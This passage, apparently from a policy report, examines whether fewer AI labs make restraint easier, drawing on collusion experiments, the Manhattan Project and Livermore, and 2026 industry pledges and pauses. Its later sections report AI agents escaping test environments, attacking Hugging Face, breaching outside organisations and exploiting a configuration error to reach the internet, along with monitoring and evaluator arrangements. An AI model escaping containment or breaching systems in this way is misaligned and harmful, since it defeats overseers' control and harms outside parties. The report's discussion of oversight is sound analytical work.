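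Even the rise from 16% to 27% may have little to do with rivalry. The companies split a fixed benefit each round, so when all of them play Safe, each gains 0.33 units with three companies, breaks even with four and loses 0.2 with five. The prompts also get longer as companies are added. Pham and colleagues ran only ten races for each combination of model, number of companies and risk level, and they do not claim to have found an effect of group size.

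Language models are poor stand-ins for firms. Changing the prompt's description of a company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised GPT-5.4-nano's rate of Unsafe play by 98 percentage points. Models may also lose track of the game. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Copies of one model also behave far more alike than people do. Human players produced all eleven of the common patterns of play that the researchers identified, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into just three.

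### How numbers affect agreement on prices

Firms can sometimes keep prices high without discussing them, by not undercutting each other. Economists call this tacit collusion. Labs that all held back without an agreement would be doing something similar, so how the number of firms affects tacit collusion is relevant to pacing.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms. Each player decided how much to produce, and higher total output meant a lower price. The researchers found some collusion with two firms. Three firms tended to produce the Nash equilibrium output, which involves no collusion. Markets with four or five firms were never collusive.

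More time may not be enough to make larger groups collude permanently. In an earlier experiment lasting 1,200 periods, behaviour slowly became more collusive. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated it and got the same result with two firms, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive.

Waichman and colleagues found a similar effect in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*. When players couldn't communicate, they colluded more often in markets with two firms than in markets with three. However, the difference was not significant among the managers tested, which matters when applying the result to company executives.

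Labs can also talk to each other. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, tested how much talking helps groups of different sizes collude. Student players each set a price from 0 to 100 for an identical product that cost nothing to make. The player with the lowest price won all the customers, and players who tied for lowest shared them. In the main experiment, players first set prices for 29 periods without communicating, then for another 24 with a minute of typed chat before each decision. The table shows the average price customers paid.

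| Number of firms | Without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices fell as the number of firms rose, with or without chat. But eight firms that could talk did slightly better than two that couldn't. Chat raised prices most when there were four firms, because two firms could already collude to some extent without it and larger groups found it harder to keep their promises.

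The standard theory explains why larger groups should struggle. If n firms share a profit M each period, each earns M/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others gets almost all of M once, but then earns nothing if everyone responds by competing the price down to zero. Suppose there is always a probability δ of another period. Loyalty is then worth M/(n(1 − δ)), which is at least M only if

δ ≥ (n − 1)/n.

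For firms to have a financial incentive to keep colluding, the probability of another period must be at least 1/2 with two firms, 3/4 with four and 7/8 with eight. Once the experiment's random ending came into play, that probability was 5/6, so eight firms should not have been able to collude. When they could chat, they often colluded anyway, which suggests that talking made people more loyal than their financial incentives alone would have.

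Price agreements broke down sooner in larger groups. When all the firms agreed on the maximum price of 100, the agreement lasted an average of 16 periods with four firms and 3.6 with eight. Larger groups were also less likely to restore a failed agreement. If the price had fallen below 99, two firms had a 19% chance of returning to 100 in the next period, compared with 1% for eight firms.

The effects of talking also lasted after it stopped. Fonseca and Normann let some four-firm groups chat in the first half of the experiment but not in the second. In the second half, these groups' prices averaged 67, although they drifted down over time, while prices in groups that had never talked averaged about 6. Each figure comes from only six markets, and results varied widely between groups, but the gap is very large.

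Talking and silent agreement can substitute for each other, which makes it harder to learn from real agreements. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, argue that firms that can easily collude without talking have less reason to form a cartel. Similarly, two labs might have no formal safety agreement because each already trusts the other to hold back, or because neither intends to hold back.

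### Why safety is different from prices

Everyone in these experiments sees every price at the end of each period, so no one can hide a price cut. But if a lab shortens its safety testing, its rivals might learn of it only after an accident, or never.

Retaliation also works differently among labs. Firms punish a price-cutter by cutting their own prices, which costs them profit but benefits their customers. Labs could punish a rival for rushing by rushing too, but that would add to the danger their agreement was meant to reduce. The threat of retaliation also deters only competitors that expect to compete again, so a lab that expected a secret burst of speed to give it a permanent lead would have little reason to fear retaliation.

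The experiments also keep the number of firms fixed. In a real market, high prices attract new competitors. If three leading labs slowed down together, a fourth could catch up, and the three would have to bring it into the agreement or give up much of the benefit.

These differences suggest that safety agreements are harder to keep than agreements on prices. One important difference could make them easier to keep, which is that a reckless AI lab might ruin itself as well as everyone else, whereas undercutting a cartel can't destroy the market. If the danger is large enough and the labs recognise it, slowing down can be in a lab's interest whatever the others do, as it is in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In these experiments, by contrast, undercutting a high price is always tempting.

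Restraint is probably easier for labs when there are fewer of them, as it is for firms selling identical products. The exact numbers are unlikely to carry over to labs, and Fonseca and Normann warn against reading their own results quantitatively. Still, tacit collusion mostly disappeared once there were three or four firms. If labs behave similarly, reducing nine labs to three might do little to help them show restraint without communicating, and giving them a good way to talk could matter more.

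### The Intelligence Rising games

Simulation games give players more freedom than these experiments, but researchers have much less control. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe lessons from Intelligence Rising, an exercise in which players explore possible AI futures, based on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. The paper emphasises that AI races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risk, and that companies' interests are hard to align with national ones.

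Over forty-three games, facilitators have many chances to notice recurring patterns, and players can try moves that an experimenter would never have offered as options. But facilitators may remember dramatic collapses better than dull successes, and they often know what the designers expect to happen. The rules also affect what players do. If the rules reward whoever reaches a powerful technology first, players will tend to race, which is then weak evidence that real labs would.

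Facilitators' impressions are therefore more useful for suggesting what to study than for estimating how likely an outcome is. To test how the number of labs affects outcomes, organisers could randomly assign games to have either two or six developers, keep the other rules the same, and have people who did not run the games score the records. The facilitators' emphasis on international cooperation suggests that such a test should include governments as well as companies, because merging all of one country's labs would leave its race with other countries in place.

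## The Manhattan Project and the second weapons laboratory

The United States has developed nuclear weapons with one weapons laboratory and with two. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project brought most of the capable nuclear physicists in America and Britain into one secret organisation. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory to compete with the first. The comparison is imperfect because the war had ended and the country faced a different rival, but the stakes were real and the records are unusually good.

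### One project for nearly everyone

General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the project. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed its laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs. Other scientists worked on reactors at the University of Chicago and on uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Toby Ord, 2022) cites an estimate that the project employed 6,000 to 10,000 scientists, a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. So many well-known physicists stopped publishing that their Soviet colleagues guessed what they were working on.

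A British team joined the Manhattan Project in 1943. Ord doubts that the Americans could have finished a bomb during the war without British help, and suggests that similar mergers could be useful in races towards other technologies. But the merger also left very few people outside the project who knew enough to check its work.

### Who checked whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If that fusion released enough energy to fuse more nitrogen, the fire could spread around the world. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than take such a risk. More calculations soon persuaded the group, including Teller, that the apparent danger came from his very cautious assumptions.

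Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first explosions. They compared how fast fusing nuclei heat the air with how fast electrons lose energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The fire can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. Where measurements were missing, the physicists chose the most dangerous plausible value. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided hard enough.

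Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The smallest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees, and no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. The report nevertheless ended with a "distant possibility" that the air would burn in some more complicated way, and a call for further work.

Teller had therefore raised the alarm, helped to dismiss it and co-written the report. Other physicists checked the calculations, but they all worked for the project. Ord points out that an ordinary academic paper gets more outside review than this work did, and that scientists who wanted their country to have the bomb were prone to wishful thinking. He suggests that, even in secret, one team could have looked for the strongest case against going ahead, and another could have studied the question without seeing the original answer.

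A few outsiders raised the question later. In 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied high pressures, wrote a letter about plans to explode a bomb under water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but argued that nobody could imagine everything that might happen so far beyond existing knowledge. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, finds no clear sign that the letter changed the tests, though he wonders whether it prompted the 1946 report. In 1975 H.C. Dudley, a radiation physicist in Chicago, revived the fear in a magazine article and asked for a modern computer calculation. Nuclear physicists scorned the article, but it seems to have led to a 1979 study at the second laboratory. The study found that a bomb could ignite the oceans only if they held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb had a yield of 20 million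 megatons.

Neither outsider found an error, but both pressed for a better demonstration. Dudley probably helped to get one, more than thirty years after the first test.

Ord's main reason for doubting the wartime check is a later mistake. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, Los Alamos detonated a hydrogen bomb that it expected to yield 5 megatons. Its scientists had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing, but that lithium reacted, and the explosion was three times as powerful as predicted. The 1946 report couldn't rule out that it had also left out a reaction that mattered. But predicting a yield requires an accurate answer, whereas the ignition calculation only had to show that losses exceeded gains, and it used deliberately exaggerated gains. Castle Bravo therefore probably makes the wartime conclusion look shakier than it was, though it's still a good reason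 to want a second team.

### Secrecy and spies

Groves wanted each person to know only what their job required. Oppenheimer insisted on an exception at Los Alamos, where scientists with the right badge could attend a weekly colloquium about problems across the laboratory. Groves considered the colloquium a security risk and accepted it reluctantly.

General Leslie Groves's rule that workers be told only what they needed for their own jobs created a safety risk at Oak Ridge. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that a visiting colleague found workers storing uranium solutions in dangerous quantities. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons, which lets a much smaller amount of uranium start a chain reaction. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain, and the plant changed its procedures.

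At least three people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist who arrived with the British team, Theodore Hall was an American physicist who joined in his teens, and David Greenglass was a machinist. All three gave away information about implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the plutonium with explosives.

Stricter compartments would probably have limited how much Fuchs and Greenglass knew about the rest of the project, but they would not have protected the central secret, implosion. Fuchs needed to understand it because he worked on its theory, and Greenglass helped make the specially shaped explosives. Having several sources also let Soviet scientists compare reports.

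By common estimates, the spies saved the Soviet programme one or two years. This weakens the argument that concentrating researchers makes secrets safer by leaving fewer sites to guard. Los Alamos was a single fenced site in the desert with censored mail, but hundreds of people there knew something valuable. Ord expects that an AI lab with equally good security would still leak its key ideas within about two months to two years. A lab that left its safety work to the end therefore couldn't count on a long lead in which to do it. He concedes that Soviet intelligence was unusually good and could appeal to communist sympathisers, who rarely wanted money.

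### Why the dissenters had little effect

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and he left that December. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds before it finished the bomb. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not start a discussion.

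Germany surrendered in May 1945, but most of the scientists stayed on the project. Organised dissent came mainly from Chicago, where much of the work was already finished. On 11 June a committee of seven led by the physicist James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would damage the trust needed for international control and set off an arms race. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island before representatives of many countries. Five days later, an official panel of Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence answered that it could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

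On 12 July the director of the Chicago laboratory, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of its scientists.

| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
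| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Most of those polled wanted a demonstration first, but 131 of the 150 chose options that allowed full military use, at least if Japan refused to surrender. The most popular option was ambiguous, because a "military demonstration" in Japan could mean an attack on a military target. Supporters and opponents of the bombing could both cite the result.

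Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, wrote a petition to President Truman. Seventy people in Chicago signed the final version, dated 17 July. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and to weigh his moral responsibilities even then. Oppenheimer would not let the petition circulate at Los Alamos. It went through army channels to Groves, whose office held it until 1 August before sending it to the Secretary of War. There is no evidence that Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

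These scientists were indispensable as a group, but that gave them little power over the decision. By July 1945 the bombs were nearly ready, so the scientists in Chicago could not have prevented their completion by refusing to work. Secrecy kept them from appealing to Congress or the public. The government took scientific advice mainly from four senior men in the project, and the scientists disagreed among themselves. Niels Bohr, a famous outsider with direct access to President Roosevelt, got further. He interested Roosevelt in bringing the Soviet Union into an agreement on the bomb, but Winston Churchill blocked the idea.

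The scientists had more success once they could speak publicly. After the war they lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, and helped secure a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. Public argument had limits, since international control failed. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the years 1944 to 1951 and concluded that experts may matter a great deal but need political skill, and that secrecy may do harm, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023).

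### What the German scientists got wrong

Britain held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, from July 1945 to January 1946, and secretly recorded their conversations. When they heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, at first refused to believe the weapon was atomic. That night he told a colleague that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, 80% of it uranium-235.

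In the transcript, Heisenberg reasons that the number of neutrons would have to double about 80 times to split enough nuclei. He imagined a neutron wandering at random for 80 steps of 6 centimetres each, which would typically take it 6 × √80, or about 54 centimetres, from where it started. He took that distance as the radius of the uranium sphere. But a chain reaction can grow even if many neutrons escape, as long as enough new ones replace them, so a much smaller sphere would work. A week later, he presented a far better calculation in a lecture to his colleagues.

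Some historians conclude from this that Heisenberg never worked out the answer during the war, while others think he knew more than he told his colleagues. A German army report from February 1942 had estimated 10 to 100 kilograms, so somebody in the programme had a reasonable figure. The recordings are better evidence of overconfidence. The scientists had assumed they were ahead, and several found it hard to accept that others had managed what they could not. Within days, some were also attributing their failure to reluctance to arm Hitler. Max von Laue, who was there, later described how the group developed this explanation in conversation.

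The German programme also mismeasured graphite, a material that can slow neutrons in a reactor, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Allied sabotage then cut off much of the programme's supply. Ord says the Germans never discovered the mistake, although some historians think officials knew purer graphite would work and judged it too expensive. British scientists made a similar mistake, which the Americans corrected. The British in turn corrected the American programme, which had planned for two years to build a bomb that used slow neutrons. Such a bomb would have blown itself apart before much of the uranium reacted.

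The British and American teams could correct each other because they worked separately and then compared results. More teams would not have helped if they had kept their findings to themselves. Germany had also driven out many possible critics. About half of the German nuclear physicists cited in the scientific literature before 1933 emigrated, so the Farm Hall group shows the weaknesses of a depleted elite as well as those of a small one.

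### A rival for Los Alamos

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Teller thought that Los Alamos was moving too slowly towards a hydrogen bomb, and campaigned for a second laboratory that would compete with it and try different ideas. The Atomic Energy Commission and its scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, resisted. They feared that a second laboratory would take scarce physicists from Los Alamos and delay work on the hydrogen bomb. The Air Force sided with Teller and tried to set up its own laboratory near Chicago, according to Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020).

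Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, explains how the opponents of a second weapons laboratory changed their minds. Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, offered to expand it into weapons work at Livermore, a former naval air station where he already had an accelerator project. Fifty-four of his laboratory's scientists and technicians had also helped plan and run an experiment for a 1951 nuclear test, and had done well. Oppenheimer and the commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, both later testified that this group of young physicists had helped persuade them.

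The dispute depended on whether a new competitor divides a fixed pool of talent or brings its own, and several of the formal models differ on the same assumption. Lawrence could staff most of the new laboratory without taking people from Los Alamos. It opened on 2 September 1952 with 123 people and a projected budget of $600,000. Within about two years it had well over a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million.

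Livermore's first director, Herbert York, expected the laboratory mainly to support Los Alamos with measurements, while also contributing new ideas. Competing with Los Alamos was not formally part of its job at first. Yet the political scientist Sybil Francis told Markoff (2011), in *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race*, that Livermore was meant to compete. Both accounts can be true, because the laboratory's supporters wanted a competitor but the commission approved a more modest role.

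The United States made the breakthrough that Teller wanted without Livermore. He and Stanislaw Ulam found the key idea for the hydrogen bomb in 1951, before Livermore opened, and Los Alamos tested a full-scale device in November 1952. Livermore's early designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, exploded so weakly that observers called them "fizzles". Its staff were still learning, so the laboratory could hardly have been a strong reviewer of Castle Bravo.

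Livermore became a serious competitor to Los Alamos within a few years. In 1956 Teller promised the navy a warhead small enough for a submarine missile, which was a bolder offer than Los Alamos was making, and Livermore delivered it. In her thesis *Warhead politics*, Francis describes two laboratories that had essentially the same mission but adopted different strategies. This difference was useful for checking designs as well as inventing them, because designers who work in different ways are less likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

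Competition also gave the country two laboratories with reasons to want more weapons and tests. In 1957, while President Eisenhower was considering a test ban, Lawrence and Teller told him that further testing could produce weapons with almost no fallout. Livermore may have both improved American warheads and made them harder to limit.

### How the two laboratories check each other

During the Cold War, each laboratory could look for weaknesses in its rival's proposals, since both wanted the contract to design the next warhead. Explosive tests settled many of the arguments. The United States stopped such tests in 1992, which made review more important. The laboratory directors now report every year on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable, and whether any problem requires a new test. A 2002 law requires each laboratory to use "red teams", including experts from the other laboratories,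 to challenge its assessments.

Unlike most outsiders, these reviewers hold security clearances, can examine the designs and have experience of building similar weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore also develop their own computer codes, so each can check the other's results without rerunning the same program. In *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a National Academies committee judged the review between them generally effective. The committee was more worried about the decline of full design competitions, which train people to find alternatives.

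Both laboratories still rely on much of the same test data and might share a mistaken belief about it. The absence of an accidental American nuclear explosion does not prove that their reviews work. Locks, handling rules and luck have all contributed, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same arsenal without a second laboratory.

### What carries over to AI labs

Ord warns against expecting the history to repeat. The wartime scientists worked for governments in a total war, but he expects companies, and perhaps open academic projects, to play a larger part in new technologies such as AI. The war also made it easier to justify secrecy and harder to dissent. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) do not think AI development is yet as secretive as the nuclear arms race was, but they argue that an AI race between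 states would encourage such secrecy and make it harder to debate the risks publicly. An official American commission has already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI.

The government's monopoly made it much easier for Los Alamos and Livermore to review each other's work. The government owned the designs and paid for both laboratories, and the University of California managed both for half a century. A physicist could show a rival a flaw without losing a customer, and the government could order the two laboratories to cooperate. AI companies have different owners, who may lose money if a competitor learns too much. The companies could still review one another's work, but someone would have to protect their commercial secrets and ensure that the reviews affected decisions.

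A bomb is also easier to judge than an AI model. Los Alamos could compare Castle Bravo's predicted and actual yields, and knew at once that it had made a mistake. Rendall and his co-authors note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measures of its capabilities are imprecise. Two competent reviewers of an AI model may therefore disagree about whether they have found a danger.

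Rotblat had no rival American bomb project to join, but an AI researcher who objects to a private lab's conduct can often move to another. The threat of leaving may make managers listen, which later employee letters have also tried to do. But if the researcher leaves, the first lab loses a critic and a competitor gains someone who can help it go faster.

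## How the leading labs have tried to coordinate

Unlike Los Alamos and Livermore, AI labs have no common owner, so they have to reach agreements themselves or wait for governments to impose rules. Only about five American companies compete at the frontier, so if having few labs makes agreement easier, there should be evidence of it since 2023. Those companies have signed several joint promises about research, testing and inspection. They have announced no joint limit on how fast they develop AI, although the heads of four of them have endorsed slowing down in some form.

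### Promises before the summer of 2026

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Members promised to support safety research, identify good practices and share what they learned with governments. They largely kept these promises, setting up a research fund of more than $10 million and announcing an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. None of this required a member to delay a product, so it shows only that a few companies can agree on measures that require little sacrifice.

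At a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The companies also promised to name the risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep those risks below their thresholds. The signatories included China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and four more companies joined later. By March 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, though xAI's was still a draft, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

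On paper, 16 companies accepted a tougher condition than the Forum's four founders had. They probably agreed because each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. Two governments had also invited the companies to a public event where refusing would have looked bad.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally contained a potentially expensive promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is strong evidence of competitive pressure, since a company concerned only with the danger of its own model would have no reason to measure its lead. As in Armstrong's race model, such a lead becomes less likely as more labs reach the frontier.

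Anthropic had also said by June that it would slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a blog critical of the company, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." The condition is harder to meet when there are more rivals. If each rival independently had an 80% chance of joining, all would join 64% of the time with two rivals and 17% of the time with eight. The 80% is invented, but any figure between 0% and 100% gives the same pattern.

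### Two separate pauses

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and slowed its other development. OpenAI announced on 18 August that the pause in training models for release had lasted two weeks. Anthropic had found that its own models breached outside organisations during tests. On 31 August it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

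Each company paused because of its own accidents, and neither made its pause depend on the other's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can pause independently like this when it thinks the danger is high enough. But the accidents had not made either company cautious for long.

Governments were already slowing the labs by other means. According to Fortune (2026), the Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models with few published rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. In July, employees of several labs signed a letter asking for the means to pace AI development internationally. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws then urged the labs to work together to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter dated 4 September on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).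 When a lab chief proposed a joint slowdown eight days later, the labs had to consider recent accidents, uneasy employees and unpredictable regulators as well as their rivals.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and gave two reasons for acting. AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack suggested that more capable agents with similar faults could do enormous damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He wanted to give companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

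Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for other labs. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter to the second step because they could notice the kind of hidden development that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

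Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Such a quick response would be hard to imagine in an industry of fifty firms. The substance of their endorsements was less impressive. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access, which it could do without anyone else's cooperation. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, later said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

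Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed. On 15 September he implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model on its own over safety and security concerns. With five labs, one refusal is a serious problem because the other four would have to persuade Meta or accept that it might catch up while they held back.

Altman's promise on evaluators probably owes more to reputation than to the ease of bargaining among a few firms. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how reputation can work through recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for AI talent can improve safety, but only if researchers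 have several employers to choose from, which they would not have under a single project. But the evidence is one employer's account of its own influence, and Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice simply because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

OpenAI had also tested the arrangement on a small scale before anyone made a pledge, so Altman was promising to expand it. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a visit by one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, between 21 July and 11 August.

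Private talks among the labs had also begun before the essay or very soon after it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report, published within days or weeks of the essay, that the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks. The talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than slowing development, the hardest subject, even though three is about the fewest parties a multilateral agreement can have.

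### The White House Accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes his view that "whoever wins AI wins". But on 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Apart from Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, these companies are the five developers that Epoch AI tracks.

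Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and tries to keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives both sets of reports and makes sure managers fix any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

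The Accord has no penalties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord also names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could comply while checking very different things. It does not limit the pace of development, which made it easier for Meta to sign. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg argued at the White House for several layers of auditing to build public confidence.

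| Arrangement | Companies | Most demanding promise | Who convened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | 4, later 6 | Share research and safety information | The companies |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16, later 20 | Withhold a model if its risks exceed the company's own thresholds | Britain and South Korea |
| Safety talks, 2026 | 3 | None announced | The companies |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 | Submit safety controls to an outside auditor and a board committee | The United States |

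Smaller groups of labs have not made stronger promises. The most demanding commitments came from the two arrangements that governments convened, one of which had the most companies of the four. Four cases are too few to prove much, and governments may have chosen moments when the companies were ready to sign. The labs have also been reluctant to accept burdensome limits, so nobody has seen whether three labs could keep an agreement to such limits more easily than nine. But the cases do suggest that having few labs is not enough to produce such an agreement.

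### What the companies did after September

OpenAI paused again before the Accord. Around 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had also improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down.

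Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's 11-day pause and ten days after Amodei's essay. This didn't contradict the essay, because releasing a finished model is different from training a more capable one. But it shows that one lab's pause, even for a safety emergency, didn't lead its closest rival to delay a product.

Both companies partly carried out their promises on evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but argues that they give less access than Altman promised. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention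 Altman's pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, the joint Accord gave OpenAI a lower standard to meet than the pledge did.

The labs limit access partly for competitive reasons. CNA reports that they worry evaluators working inside one company could take its secrets to another. Because so few people can competently examine a frontier model, a lab may reasonably expect its rivals to try to hire those who have just inspected its model.

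Anthropic went further in slowing development, but again acted alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Smaller research projects continued during the pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to work on safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 others were following. This fits the assumption in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model that speed and safety draw on the same people.

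Outsiders can't easily check the delay because, as Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. But some delay probably occurred, since the company had told prospective investors in an October filing that it was delaying a model by more than a month, and a false statement there would have been legally risky. The filing also complicates Mowshowitz's earlier reading that Anthropic had ruled out slowing down unilaterally, because the company was willing to give up at least a few weeks. Tech Trenches also cites Amodei's statement that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June probably used up much of a lead of several months.

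Anthropic's other new measure was a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security research can continue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time and that Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

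Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months. The actual delays could be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models and their own ideas while they waited. Anthropic's rule is better understood as a trial of the procedure than as a significant slowdown.

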